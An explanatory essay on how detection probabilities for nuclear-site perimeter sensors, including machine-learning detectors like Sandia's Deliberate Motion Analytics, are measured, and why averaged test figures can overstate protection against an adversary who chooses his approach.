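# Detection probability against an adversary who chooses inputs

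## What is a detection probability, and where does the number come from?

In physical security, the detection probability of a sensor, written P_D, is the chance, under stated conditions, that the sensor picks up an intrusion and that whoever assesses the alarm recognises it as an intrusion. Engineers who protect nuclear power plants and stores of nuclear material usually quote it as one figure with a confidence level; the American target for perimeter sensors is 90% at 95% confidence. They get the figure by sending testers across the ground the sensor covers and counting the alarms.

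The sensor is one part of a physical protection system, which includes the fences, cameras, locks, guards and procedures that protect a target from theft or sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the system's work into detection, which means noticing the intruder, delay, which means slowing him down with barriers, and response, which means reaching him and stopping him before he finishes. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) measures detection by P_D, delay by time, and response by both the probability that the guards arrive soon enough and the probability that they then win.

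Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for guards to respond. A training table from Oak Ridge National Laboratory breaks an imaginary theft into six steps that take 130 seconds in total, against guards who need 50 seconds to respond. When the thief gets through the third obstacle, the storage-room door, exactly 50 seconds remain, so an alarm after that point comes too late. The outcome therefore depends on the sensors that cover the first three steps, and an analyst needs a detection probability, P_D, for each of them. If each had a P_D of 0.9 and they failed independently, one thief in a thousand would get past all three. The standard calculation, given in *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, multiplies P_D by other factors to get the chance of interrupting the intruder in time.

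A vulnerability assessment estimates how well a protection system would stop a defined adversary. Someone first has to define that adversary. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does so through the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a facility must be able to stop. The NRC has had one in its regulations since 1979. It covers details such as the number of attackers and their training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, and the agency keeps most of the underlying threat analysis from the public. For someone testing a single perimeter sensor, the description is just a list of ways to move. For intruders on the ground, Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, lists walkers, runners, crawlers, jumpers and rollers.

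### Sensing and assessment

P_D has two factors. Bishop (2008), in *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, writes it as

P_D = P_S × P_A

where P_S is the probability of sensing, the chance that an intrusion sets off the alarm, and P_A is the probability of assessment, the chance that the alarm, once raised, gets the right verdict. Usually the verdict comes from a guard looking at a camera picture. With both factors at 0.9, P_D is only 0.81. Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017), in *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a technical report for the NRC, are blunt about the second factor: "Detection without assessment is not considered detection."

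A high P_S doesn't help when P_A is close to zero, as a break-in in July 2012 showed. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got into the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but guards ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras watching the area were broken, according to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. It took 20 minutes for a single guard to come and look, the article says. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms".

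The term "detection" can mislead anyone comparing test reports. Horowitz (2026), in *Topical Report for DMA*, points out that the NRC uses "detection" for what the Department of Energy calls "sensing", and treats assessment separately. A "probability of detection" in an American document may therefore be P_S alone, which doesn't account for the guard or the camera.

### Nuisance alarms, false alarms and the threshold

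Sensors also go off when nobody is there. An alarm with a known and harmless cause, such as a rabbit or a gust of rain, is a nuisance alarm. An alarm with no identifiable cause is a false alarm, which may point to a fault in the equipment. Definitions vary slightly. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), in notes for a training course, treats false alarms as a subset of nuisance alarms, while Bowen and colleagues use "false alarm" only for alarms generated by the equipment. The NRC's guidance, as Horowitz summarises it, is to limit each kind to one per zone per day. A zone is a stretch of perimeter up to 100 metres long.

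Making a sensor more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. A microwave link, for example, has a transmitter at one end of a strip of ground and a receiver at the other. Anything that moves in the strip disturbs the signal, and the receiver raises an alarm when the disturbance exceeds a set threshold. If an engineer lowers the threshold, fainter disturbances will set off the alarm, whether they come from an intruder or from something else, such as rain. The sensor measures only the size of the disturbance, and the sizes produced by rain and by people overlap, so no threshold can separate the two.

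Russell reproduces a radar screen showing about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm during a brief shower. On one rainy day at a traditional perimeter, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) counted about 5,000 alarms from radar and video, an average of one every 17 seconds. With that many alarms, guards stop believing them, which Sandia's trainers call the "cry wolf" syndrome, and P_A falls. So a more sensitive sensor can lower P_D. In an invented example, a lower threshold raises P_S from 0.90 to 0.97, but the extra nuisance alarms reduce P_A from 0.95 to 0.80, so P_D drops from about 0.86 to about 0.78.

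### Thirty crossings

In its guidance, the NRC asks for a 90% probability of detection, at 95% confidence, against a person of at least 35 kilograms who walks, crawls, runs, jumps or rolls through the perimeter. Russell notes that testers that light are hard to find, so larger adults do the walking and running, and a 12-inch aluminium sphere on a string simulates a person crawling. Each crossing is a trial with two outcomes, alarm or no alarm.

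Suppose that the sensor has some fixed but unknown chance p of catching any one crossing, and that the outcome of one crossing has no bearing on the next. The chance of 30 detections in 30 crossings is then p multiplied by itself 30 times, p^30. For a poor sensor with p = 0.8 this is about one in 800. For p = 0.9 it is 4%. The value of p at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance is

p^30 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905.

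Any sensor with a detection probability below 0.905 would have had less than one chance in twenty of producing this record, which is what "0.90 at 95% confidence" means. The 95% describes the method, in that testers who always set their lower limit this way will set it too high at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular sensor has a 95% chance of being good.

The sensor missed nothing, so 0.90 is also not the best estimate of its performance. According to training notes from Sandia National Laboratories, the figure mostly reflects too little testing to prove anything better. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, reports a more recent case in which a perimeter system sensed 35 out of 35 intruders in each of four groups: walkers, runners, hands-and-knees crawlers and belly crawlers. He gives 92% at 95% confidence for each group,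 which is 0.05^(1/35), and correctly labels it a probability of sensing. The remaining 8% reflects uncertainty, since the system missed no one.

Demonstrating a high detection probability takes many tests. By the IAEA's table, 29 straight successes support a figure of 0.90 at 95% confidence, and 59 support 0.95. By the same formula, 0.99 takes 299 straight successes and 0.999 takes 2,995. One miss in 30 tests lowers the supported figure to about 0.85. A sensor with a true detection probability of 0.95 gets through 30 crossings without a miss only about a fifth of the time, which is why the IAEA calls the no-miss test practical only where the real value is close to 100%. American plants can instead run one performance test a week, with no further testing required if the sensor succeeds in 50 weeks out of 52. By the same arithmetic, that result supports about 0.88, slightly short of the 0.90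 target, though the tests are spread over a whole year.

The arithmetic above assumes that p is fixed and that crossings do not affect one another. Applying the result to future intrusions also assumes that they will resemble independent draws from the mix of conditions the testers tried, called the test distribution. The IAEA implicitly makes this assumption when it explains a P_D of 90% as a 90% chance that the sensor will detect an intrusion attempt, without specifying who makes the attempt or in what weather. According to Bishop, P_D depends on the target's size and speed, the hardware, the installation, the sensitivity setting, the weather, the state of maintenance and the method of intrusion. Thirty crossings by the same tester on one dry afternoon share most of these conditions, so they are closer to one trial than to thirty.

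Testers seldom choose test conditions at random. The baseline test in Russell's plan is a grid, with a walk, a run and a drag of the sphere at every ten metres from 0 to 100. That is sensible coverage, and the difference between a grid and a random sample probably matters little for equipment faults and weather, because they don't adapt to the sensor. It may matter more for an intruder, who might study the sensor first. According to Sandia's course notes, P_D cannot be determined without a defined threat.

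### Learned detectors and chosen inputs

The microwave link responds to one physical quantity, and an engineer wrote the rule that turns it into an alarm. A learned detector is a sensor whose alarm rule comes from a model trained on data instead of from an engineer. Developers collect recordings with and without intruders, label them, and use a training procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as often as possible.

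In an early example from Sandia, *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (2018), Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues used surveillance video of a fence line, recorded by day and night, in sun and rain, with animals and with people who walked, ran or rolled. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced each frame to a list of features, and a second network used the sequence of features to sort short clips into "background" and "person". The best single model sorted about 93% of the clips correctly. That figure doesn't distinguish between false positives, which are nuisance alarms, and false negatives, which are missed intruders. The researchers proposed placing such a model between the sensor and the guard. If the model classed an alarm as a nuisance with high confidence, the system would log the alarm without showing it to anyone. The model would then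 do part of the assessment that P_A represents in the formula.

A model that combines many features can separate rain from people where a threshold on one signal cannot. In a test by Sandia National Laboratories, machine-learning fusion of the sensors on one perimeter cut nuisance alarms from about 8.86 a day to 0.02, while detecting one fewer of 133 real events than the conventional system. On the rainy day with 5,000 alarms, a fused algorithm called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which also uses machine learning, raised no nuisance alarms. Making any one trained model more sensitive still increases nuisance alarms, but the tradeoff is much better than with the conventional system.

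It is harder to predict which intrusions a camera-based detector will miss than it is for the microwave link. The input is everything about an intrusion and its surroundings that reaches the sensor. For the microwave link, the input is essentially the size of one disturbance, and an engineer can reason from physics about where that disturbance will be weak. For a camera, the input is a stream of pictures, each made up of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and training determines where the boundary between "person" and "background" falls among all possible pictures. Even a long test samples only a few points on either side of that boundary.

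An adversary chooses the input when he takes the sensor into account in deciding where, when and how to cross. He does not control everything, and he may know little about the detector, but his intrusion is no longer a random draw from the test distribution. A learned detector that catches 98% of the intrusions in that distribution has a better than even chance of a perfect score in 30 trials. An intruder whose attempt is a random draw from the distribution has a 2% chance of getting past it. An intruder who has found one input among the missed 2%, and can reproduce it, has a close to 100% chance against the same detector with the same test record.

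The NRC seems to have had a worry of this sort about DMA. By July 2024 Sandia had tested the algorithm in a range of settings, and detection improved and nuisance alarms fell in every setting for which it had final results. After hearing these results, the NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to look for any unacceptable weaknesses the earlier tests had missed. Russell's plan for the assessment begins with the grid of walks, runs and sphere drags. Specialists then learn how the sensors and the algorithm work, think up their own ways across, and try them. The grid can yield a familiar percentage, but it is much less clear what number, if any, the specialists' attempts should yield, or how it would relate to that percentage. Is a detection probability a property of the sensor, or only of the sensor paired with a particular adversary strategy? And what does it mean once the intruder picks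 the input?

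## Does the number belong to the sensor or to the pairing of sensor and adversary?

The conditions that Bishop lists for P_D sort into three groups. Some describe the sensor, some describe the intruder and what he does, and the weather belongs to neither. Detection probability is therefore a function of three things,

p(s, a, e),

where s is the sensor as installed, along with the cameras and guards that assess its alarms, a is the adversary strategy, meaning the way the intruder chooses the input, and e is the environment. A single figure for the sensor is a weighted average of this function:

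P_D = Σ w(a, e) × p(s, a, e).

The sum runs over the strategies and environments that the testers tried, and w(a, e) is the share of trials they gave to each combination. The weights come from the test plan, not from any property of the sensor.

Take an invented sensor and three ways of approaching it, in the same weather throughout. The sensor detects the first approach with probability 0.99, the second with probability 0.95 and the third with probability 0.40. The testers spend 60% of their crossings on the first, 35% on the second and 5% on the third, so the average is

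0.60 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.947,

and they report about 0.95. An intruder who knows about the third approach and is able to use it faces 0.40.

Testing ten thousand crossings in the same proportions would narrow the uncertainty in the average to within half a percentage point, but it would not change the 0.40. This sensor, like any with a true average near 0.95, also has about a one in five chance of passing the 30-crossing test without a miss.

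The average can mislead even when the intruder doesn't know the sensor's weakness. If three of these sensors stand in a row, all with the same weakness, multiplying their average miss rates (0.0535 × 0.0535 × 0.0535) suggests that about one intruder in 6,500 gets past all three. But an intruder who crosses the first sensor in a certain way may well cross the other two the same way. If he picks his approach at random from the testers' mix and uses it at all three sensors, he gets past them all about once in 92 attempts, even when the misses are otherwise independent. Nearly all of those successes come from the third approach.

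A sensor's P_D depends on the adversary's capabilities, so the figure has to refer to a defined threat. In its course notes, Sandia National Laboratories warns security engineering students about salesmen who quote a P_D of 0.97 for their sensor, and calls a P_D number "useless unless the testing criteria is well described". Sandia recommends a test bed in the same environment as the facility, with testers who have the skills and equipment that the designers expect of the adversary.

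The same notes list P_D as one of three performance measures "of the sensor itself", along with the nuisance alarm rate and the sensor's vulnerability to defeat. Listing vulnerability separately suggests that the trainers don't expect P_D to cover an intruder who knows how to defeat the sensor. A newer training module, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), writes P_D as a function of four quantities: the probability of a sensor alarm, the time needed for communication and assessment, the probability of correct assessment, and the nuisance alarm rate. The function has no separate term for the adversary, although the probability of an alarm depends on him.

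### One radar in sixteen conditions

In *Characterization of Intrusion Detection System Performance using Design of Experiments*, Mitchiner, Snell and Griffin (2007) describe trials of a ground radar that show how much the conditions matter. They tested it in two ways. The conventional way took 150 pass/fail trials and produced five probabilities of sensing, each for one condition, with no account of terrain or vegetation. The other way varied seven factors at once, with two values for each: vegetation height, number of people, starting distance, walking speed, and the radar's mounting height, tilt and scan angle. They ran 16 of the 128 possible combinations, three times each, and measured how far away a walker was when the radar first sensed him.

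The average distance ranged from 413 to 1,386 metres. The upper end reflects the test more than the radar, since nobody started more than 1,400 metres away. Vegetation height had the largest effect, and mounting height and starting distance also mattered. The number of walkers and their speed made no significant difference.

Suppose a site needs to sense walkers at least 500 metres out. The radar met that requirement in 36 of the 48 runs, or 75%. It failed every time in the four conditions that combined taller vegetation with a lower mounting and succeeded every time in the other twelve, so the 75% depends on which 16 conditions the researchers picked.

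Mitchiner and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results to predict the sensing distance in untested conditions. It adds up a separate effect for each of the three factors that mattered. For short vegetation, the higher mounting and a start at 1,200 metres, it gives about 1,296 metres, which would mean that the radar sensed the walker before he set off. The formula fails partly because the effects don't simply add. With the radar mounted high, tall vegetation made little difference in three conditions out of four, but with the radar mounted low, it cut the distance by more than half. The researchers saw signs of this interaction, and they call choosing the right factors the key to any such test.

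These trials bear mostly on s and e, but they are also a warning about a, because an average looks just as tidy when the tester has left out an important factor.

### Detection as a curve

Engineers who look for cracks in engine parts and pipe welds have a similar problem, and their usual answer is a curve. In non-destructive testing, which means inspecting a part without cutting it up, the probability of detection is the fraction of flaws of a given size that an inspection should find, if they are there. That is the definition in the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). A common form of the curve, which Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, use for welds in nuclear plants, is

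POD(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ − β₂x)),

where x is the depth of the crack as a fraction of the wall's thickness, and an analyst chooses β₁ and β₂ to fit a record of hits and misses. With invented values of −3 and 10, the inspection finds 12% of cracks that go a tenth of the way through the wall, half of those that go three tenths of the way, and 95% of those that go six tenths. Anyone who wanted a better overall percentage could get it by putting more deep cracks in the test set.

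According to AFGROW, a website for engineers who model crack growth, NASA has qualified inspection vendors on cracks of one fixed size, while the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve. The 30-crossing test of a perimeter sensor is closer to NASA's method. According to the Department of Defense handbook, a demonstration should use the curve to establish the largest crack that the system can miss, rather than the smallest it can find. Cracks don't choose their size, but an intruder would ask a similar question about what the sensor can miss.

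A curve can also be an average that hides differences between the objects inspected. One example in the handbook uses real inspections of four different disks. If the analyst pools the disks as if they were alike, the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time, at 95% confidence, is 132 thousandths of an inch (about 3.4 millimetres). If the analyst allows for the differences between disks, it is 788 thousandths (about 20 millimetres). The average curve is the same in both analyses, and it represents none of the four disks. The handbook compares the mistake of pooling them to averaging the weights of a grape and a grapefruit. The pooled figure reflects how well the analyst knows the average, but a user wants to know how the next inspection will go.

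Meyer and Holmes similarly suggest that a curve which 95% of inspection teams would reach may suit a safety calculation better than the usual average over teams, because several teams do worse than the average. Depth alone isn't enough to describe a crack, either. In each of three programmes that tested small pipe welds, inspectors working from the outside found cracks that run around the pipe more reliably than cracks that run along it. The three programmes' curves also disagreed. Possible reasons include differences in the mix of crack depths, in how the cracks were made and in how the data were analysed. Meyer and Holmes use "intrinsic" probability of detection to mean one that is intrinsic to an examination scenario. The industry's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* likewise limits the result to "a specific set of examination parameters".

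### The reference class problem

The probability of a single event seems to depend on how someone classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose a man runs across a perimeter on a wet night. His crossing belongs to the class of runs, the class of crossings in the rain, and the class of crossings at that spot, and the sensor may have a different detection rate in each.

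Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem, often treated as an objection to defining probability as frequency, affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision. He responds by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. An alarm then has a probability only given some description of the crossing, which is how p(s, a, e) works. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem of which description to act on. Treating the probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is to understand which objective facts should constrain the belief.

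An older rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a perimeter sensor, narrowing the class soon leaves too little data. A test programme may include plenty of runs and some rain, but very few runs in the rain at one spot. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for anyone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Such tools probably help with nuisance alarms, which a site gets all the time, but they help much less with real intrusions, which a nuclear site may never see.

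In standard examples such as insurance, the insurer has to decide which class a customer belongs to, but the customer can't choose his age. An intruder can choose some of his own classes, and he knows which ones he has chosen. In the invented example, an intruder about to use the third approach should expect a detection probability of 0.40. A guard who knows only that somebody is coming has to average over the approaches, with weights that the test plan can't supply. The intruder and the guard may therefore assign different probabilities to the same crossing without either being wrong.

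### Three answers

Repeating the same test should give about the same P_D, and buyers need some way to compare products, so a manufacturer has some reason to call P_D a stable disposition of the sensor, much as fragility is a disposition of a glass. But which of two sensors has the higher P_D can depend on how the test weights the approaches. Suppose a rival sensor detects the three approaches with probabilities 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85. In the testers' mix it averages 0.917, below the original sensor's 0.947. If the third approach made up more than about 11% of the crossings, with the other two in the same proportion as before, the rival would have the higher average. The rival is also more than twice as likely as the original to detect an intruder who always uses the third approach.

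The whole table of probabilities belongs to the sensor, whether that sensor is a camera or a guard. Similarly, a glass may break when dropped and survive being washed, and both are facts about the glass. If one sensor beats another in every row of the table, a buyer can rank them without weighting the rows. Otherwise, a ranking by one number depends partly on the test plan.

Another view is that detection probability belongs to the pairing, so the 0.40 describes the sensor and the third approach together. This handles the example well, but "the third approach" is itself a reference class. Most learned detectors give the same output for exactly the same input, so for these detectors the probability of sensing one crossing, specified down to the last pixel, is either 0 or 1. A figure of 0.40 is possible only because "the third approach" covers many slightly different crossings.

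That 0.40 could arise in two ways. Wind and camera noise might determine the outcome at random, so that every attempt has a 40% chance of detection. Or the sensor might always detect some versions of the approach and never detect others, in which case an intruder who could tell the versions apart and repeat one that works would face a detection probability near zero. A test record of "third approach, 40%" is consistent with both. To be useful, a description of a strategy must therefore distinguish all the variations in the input that the adversary can control, and only those.

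The view closest to Sandia's training notes is that P_D belongs to the sensor once the threat is defined. This suits nuclear sites, where operators already have a design basis threat. But such a description mostly covers what the adversary has and knows, and leaves open what he will do. If the defined adversary can use all three approaches, the sensor still has three detection probabilities, one for each.

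Reducing the detection probabilities for the different approaches to one number requires a further rule. An average would again need weights. Taking the lowest gives 0.40, which depends on the sensor and the threat but not on what any particular intruder decides. Analysts apply much the same rule when they look for the weakest path into a facility. If the defined adversary lacks the equipment needed for the third approach, the lowest figure for the same sensor is 0.95. Both figures are correct for their threats.

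An intruder who can wait can partly choose the weather, so the conditions he can wait for belong with his strategy. Those the operator controls, such as the height of the grass, belong with the sensor. With those adjustments and an explicit rule, the fixed-threat view seems the best of the three for anyone who has to put a number in an assessment, though it assumes that somebody can fill in the table.

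### Why a learned detector is harder to tabulate

A crack curve works because detection depends mostly on one measurable quantity, size. The Department of Defense handbook requires analysts to define "size" so that targets of similar size produce similar output from the equipment. It warns that this is hard to do for shapeless targets such as corrosion.

Conventional perimeter sensors such as the microwave link come reasonably close to meeting the condition, and Bishop's list of performance criteria for an intruder is short: weight, size, shape, speed and way of moving. It is doubtful whether a camera with a trained model behind it meets the condition. Two people of the same build who walk the same line at the same speed can produce quite different pictures. Some of the differences will affect the model's output, and nobody has a list of which ones.

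Even if all the features were known, there would soon be too many combinations to test. Ten features with three values each make 59,049 combinations. Supporting a detection probability of 0.90 at 95% confidence takes 29 clean crossings for each one, or about 1.7 million in total. Experimenters therefore test a fraction of the combinations and assume that the effects roughly add up, as in the radar trials. That assumption already caused problems for a radar tested on seven factors, and it seems much less safe for a neural network, which learns to use features in combination. Better statistics can help. *Multivariate probability of detection modeling including categorical variables and higher-order response models* (Knott, Schubert Kabban and Aldrin, 2025) extends detection curves to several variables and their interactions, and demonstrates the method on simulated data. But the analyst has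 to name the variables first, and nobody starts with a complete list for a learned detector.

Published results for learned sensors are accordingly narrow. *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019) describes a system that listens for ground vibrations along a fibre-optic cable. The system reached 99.9% reliability for excavators less than 10 metres away, given 90 seconds of signal and a limit of one false alarm a month. This result is well stated because it specifies the target, distance, time and false alarm rate, but it provides no figure for any other kind of target.

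The tests of Sandia's fused algorithm were broader. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) lists six security environments, with an improvement in all but one. That is decent evidence that the benefit carries over from one kind of site to another, though not to every kind. But a list of environments mainly fills in e. To fill in a, the testers also have to decide which differences between intruders count as different strategies, and with a learned detector they may not find out which differences matter until it has missed someone.

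## How do nuclear vulnerability assessments allow for the adversary's choice?

Analysts who assess nuclear sites assume that the adversary will look for the easiest way in. They list the routes and tactics open to the adversary in the design basis threat, estimate how well the protection system would perform against each, and judge the system by its worst result. But the detection figure for any one tactic is usually an average over test trials. This works well as long as the adversary's important choices are about which listed tactic to use, not how to carry it out.

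### Paths and scenarios

A path is a series of actions, each at a particular place in the facility, that takes the adversary to his target. For every credible path, the IAEA wants an estimate of the probability of interruption, the chance that the system detects the adversary early enough for guards to reach him before he finishes. The path with the lowest probability is the most vulnerable, and the IAEA uses that probability to rate the whole design. If it is too low, the IAEA considers the design inadequate, however well the design does on the other paths.

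Even a small site has many paths. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (2007), teaching material for security engineers, divides a sample facility into six layers of protection with one to three ways through each. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, possibly by another route, so he has 72 × 72 = 5,184 complete paths. He can use force, stealth or deceit on any path.

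Analysts leave much of the search for paths to software. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding report by staff of Sandia and the NRC, describes tools that generate paths through a model of the site and sort them by probability of interruption. The user can set the point at which the simulated adversary stops trying to avoid detection and starts to hurry. But the report points out that the tools can't find a route that nobody has entered into the model.

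A scenario is much more detailed than a path and includes the attackers' equipment, their plan and any help from an insider. The IAEA asks for scenarios that present "the maximum practicable challenges" to the facility while staying within the design basis threat. Experts may start from the worst path the software found or propose their own. They then play out the attack on a tabletop, in a computer simulation or in an exercise with people acting as the attackers. The IAEA doesn't expect a detailed scenario for every class of attack, because time and money are limited.

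Byrum and colleagues score each scenario by its system effectiveness,

P_E = P_I × P_N,

where P_I is the probability of interruption and P_N is the probability that the guards, having reached the adversary, defeat him. They recommend several hundred simulated attacks per scenario. They also rule out averaging P_E over scenarios, since adversaries can choose the scenario that suits them best.

Suppose a site has three scenarios, with P_E of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is about 0.82, but the relevant figure is 0.60, because an adversary who knew which scenario to pick would choose the third. If the site needed 0.80, it would pass on the average but fail against that adversary. Adding a fourth scenario that the guards nearly always win, at 0.99, would raise the average to 0.86 without making the site safer. The lowest figure would stay at 0.60 until the site improved its defences against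 the third scenario.

The lowest figure covers only the scenarios on the list. Adding scenarios can lower it but never raise it, so a high minimum may mean that the site is well protected or only that the list is short.

### Averages within a tactic

Each scenario needs a detection probability for every sensor the adversary passes. Byrum and colleagues stress that this probability depends on the adversary's method, so force, stealth and deceit at the same entrance each have a different value. They want the values to come from performance tests where possible, and to reflect actual performance, "not an upper or lower threshold".

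Analysts have a good reason to use realistic values. Three independent sensors, each with a detection probability of 0.90, together miss one intruder in 1,000. If each is instead assigned a lower confidence limit of 0.75, they miss about one in 64. An analyst who used the pessimistic value at every step would soon make the system look hopeless, and might spend the budget on the wrong problem. The report warns that poor data can produce unrealistic vulnerabilities and misdirect resources in this way.

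The report allows for uncertainty by attaching an interval to each value. The preferred method is to run enough tests for 95% confidence. Where that isn't possible, analysts should use the adjusted Wald interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary hits and misses so that a small number of tests doesn't look too conclusive. In an example with made-up data, a microwave sensor that misses 2 of 20 intrusions has a best-estimate detection probability of 0.86, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.98.

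This interval allows for having too few trials, but not for an adversary who chooses among different versions of the same tactic.

The report also suggests giving recent tests more weight, for example 60% for the current year and 40% for the year before. A sensor that detected 98% of test intrusions last year and 80% this year would then score about 87%. This weighting may be a sensible way to smooth out a noisy record, but if the drop is real, it overstates the sensor's current detection probability, which is 80%.

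In the approach that Byrum and colleagues recommend for commercial plants, the simulated battle uses the average detection probabilities, so a sensor detects the attackers in some runs, while in others they get past it and may meet the next one. Four hundred runs are enough to estimate a P_E of 0.60 to within about five percentage points, provided that the detection values are right. But even if the simulated adversary has picked the best route and tactic, chance determines whether he gets past a sensor. He does not choose the version of the tactic that the sensor misses.

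The report also classifies the weather at the time of an attack as inherently random, which is reasonable only if the adversary can't wait for favorable weather.

### When the structure is sound

The figure that comes out of this process has the form

reported figure = min over t of A(t), with A(t) = Σ w(x | t) × p(s, x).

Here t is a listed tactic, x is one version of it, p(s, x) is the probability that sensor s detects that version, and w(x | t) is the share of the tactic's trials in which testers used that version. The formula covers a single sensor for simplicity. The worst-case detection probability is the minimum of p(s, x) over every version of every tactic open to the defined adversary. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so apart from sampling error the reported figure is never below the worst case and may be far above it.

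The two figures are close when the sensor detects all versions of a tactic about equally well. The average is also about right if detection varies between versions but the adversary can't exploit the difference, either because he doesn't know which versions the sensor misses or because he can't reproduce them reliably in the field. In that case, the mix of versions tested still has to resemble the mix he would use by chance.

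Testers can also approximate the worst case by using a stand-in that is harder to detect than any real intruder. For radar and microwave sensors, they use the 12-inch aluminium sphere. Russell puts its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, at 0.07 square metres, compared with an estimated 0.1 for a person crawling on his belly and 0.3 for one on hands and knees. A sensor that responds mainly to the strength of the reflection should detect the person more easily than the sphere. *Detecting Waterborne Threats* (Pickrell, 2025) shows a sonar test target 10 to 100 times smaller than a diver, apparently for the same reason.

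With a stand-in like this, a few standard trials can represent a whole tactic fairly well. The sample test plans in the IAEA's guidance use standard trials throughout. For a microwave sensor, testers pull a sphere across the zone at 0.3 metres per second, and the sensor passes if the results support a detection probability of 0.88 at 85% confidence. For motion sensors in a storage room, one tester walks and then crawls along each of three set paths, making six trials in all. Even if the sensors detected the tester every time, three trials of each tactic would support a detection probability of only about 0.37 at 95% confidence, so the plan is better understood as a check on coverage.

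For a learned detector, nobody knows which stand-in is hardest to detect. A camera model trained to recognise people should ignore an aluminium ball, so dragging one past it shows little about whether the model would detect a crawling person. Without a known hardest case, the test result depends on how finely the testers divide the tactic into cases.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of test walkers. Someone sorts the trials into two equal groups by some feature of the input and finds rates of 100% and 90%. Splitting the weaker group in half gives 100% and 80%, another split gives 100% and 60%, and a fourth gives 100% and 20%. The detector and the trials haven't changed, so an assessment that lists "walking" as a single tactic would still report 95%. But the lowest rate is now 20%, for a group that contains one walker in sixteen.

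Splitting can also mislead by making a detector look worse than it is. Suppose that the detector catches 95% of walkers in each of 16 groups, and that testers run 30 trials in each. There is about a 96% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 90% or lower by chance. The lowest rate from many small samples therefore isn't a fair estimate of the worst case, and testers would need to run fresh trials on any group that looked weak. They would also have to know which feature to split on, and with a learned detector they often don't.

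An average within a tactic can also put the scenarios in the wrong order. Suppose the scenario with a P_E of 0.90 relies on this detector, with a 0.95 chance of detection in time and a 0.95 chance that the guards then win. If the adversary can use the way of walking that the detector catches only 20% of the time, P_E falls to 0.19. The site would then spend money on the scenario at 0.60 while a much weaker one was still listed at 0.90.

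Byrum and colleagues refuse to average over scenarios because adversaries choose between them. The same reasoning applies to versions of a single tactic whenever the adversary can tell them apart and carry out the one he wants. That depends on his knowledge and skill, which a design basis threat could in principle specify. The only apparent reason to treat the two kinds of choice differently is the practical one that scenarios are few enough to list.

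The IAEA's guidance partly allows for the adversary's choice. Tests should cover all the tactics and defeat methods in the design basis threat, under different conditions and at different times of day, and analysts should keep a library of defeat methods that they revise when equipment changes. The guidance also includes simulated attacks by skilled testers among its methods. But performance tests should be repeatable, so that different experts using the same plan get comparable results. Standard trials easily meet that requirement, but tests in which people invent their own defeat methods probably won't, because a second team may have better ideas than the first.

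### Deliberate Motion Analytics

This matters for DMA, the fused algorithm for which the NRC requested a vulnerability assessment. Sandia developed it with Management Sciences Inc. DMA takes reports from several commercial sensors, joins those that seem to come from one moving object into a track, and raises an alarm when the track looks like deliberate movement towards the site. Sandia published reports on pilot deployments at the Donald C. Cook and Waterford III nuclear plants in 2022 and at Monticello in 2024. Pickrell says a version for water intakes went through more than 230 swim tests in fiscal year 2024, and lists a pilot at the Crane Clean Energy plant and a preliminary vulnerability assessment among the work for 2025.

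DMA is not clearly trained or rule-based, unlike the microwave link, which is rule-based, and Sandia's 2018 video classifier, which was trained. In a 2021 report, Russell described a two-layer design for DMA that uses machine learning. Sandia slides from 2023 list machine learning alongside Bayesian networks and multi-hypothesis tracking, a method that keeps several explanations of the sensor reports open until later reports favour one. Sandia's *Deliberation Motion Analytics Results* (2026) lists Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking but not machine learning, though many people would count clustering as a form of it.

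DMA is probably a hybrid, in which engineers wrote the tracking logic and fitted some of the parameters to data. None of these descriptions specifies which parts were written and which were fitted. The video analytics that feed DMA on Sandia's test bed may well contain a trained model. For an assessor, how DMA is classified probably matters less than whether anyone can list the features of an intrusion that determine the output. Engineers can reason about the parts they wrote, which is an advantage over a detector that learned everything from examples.

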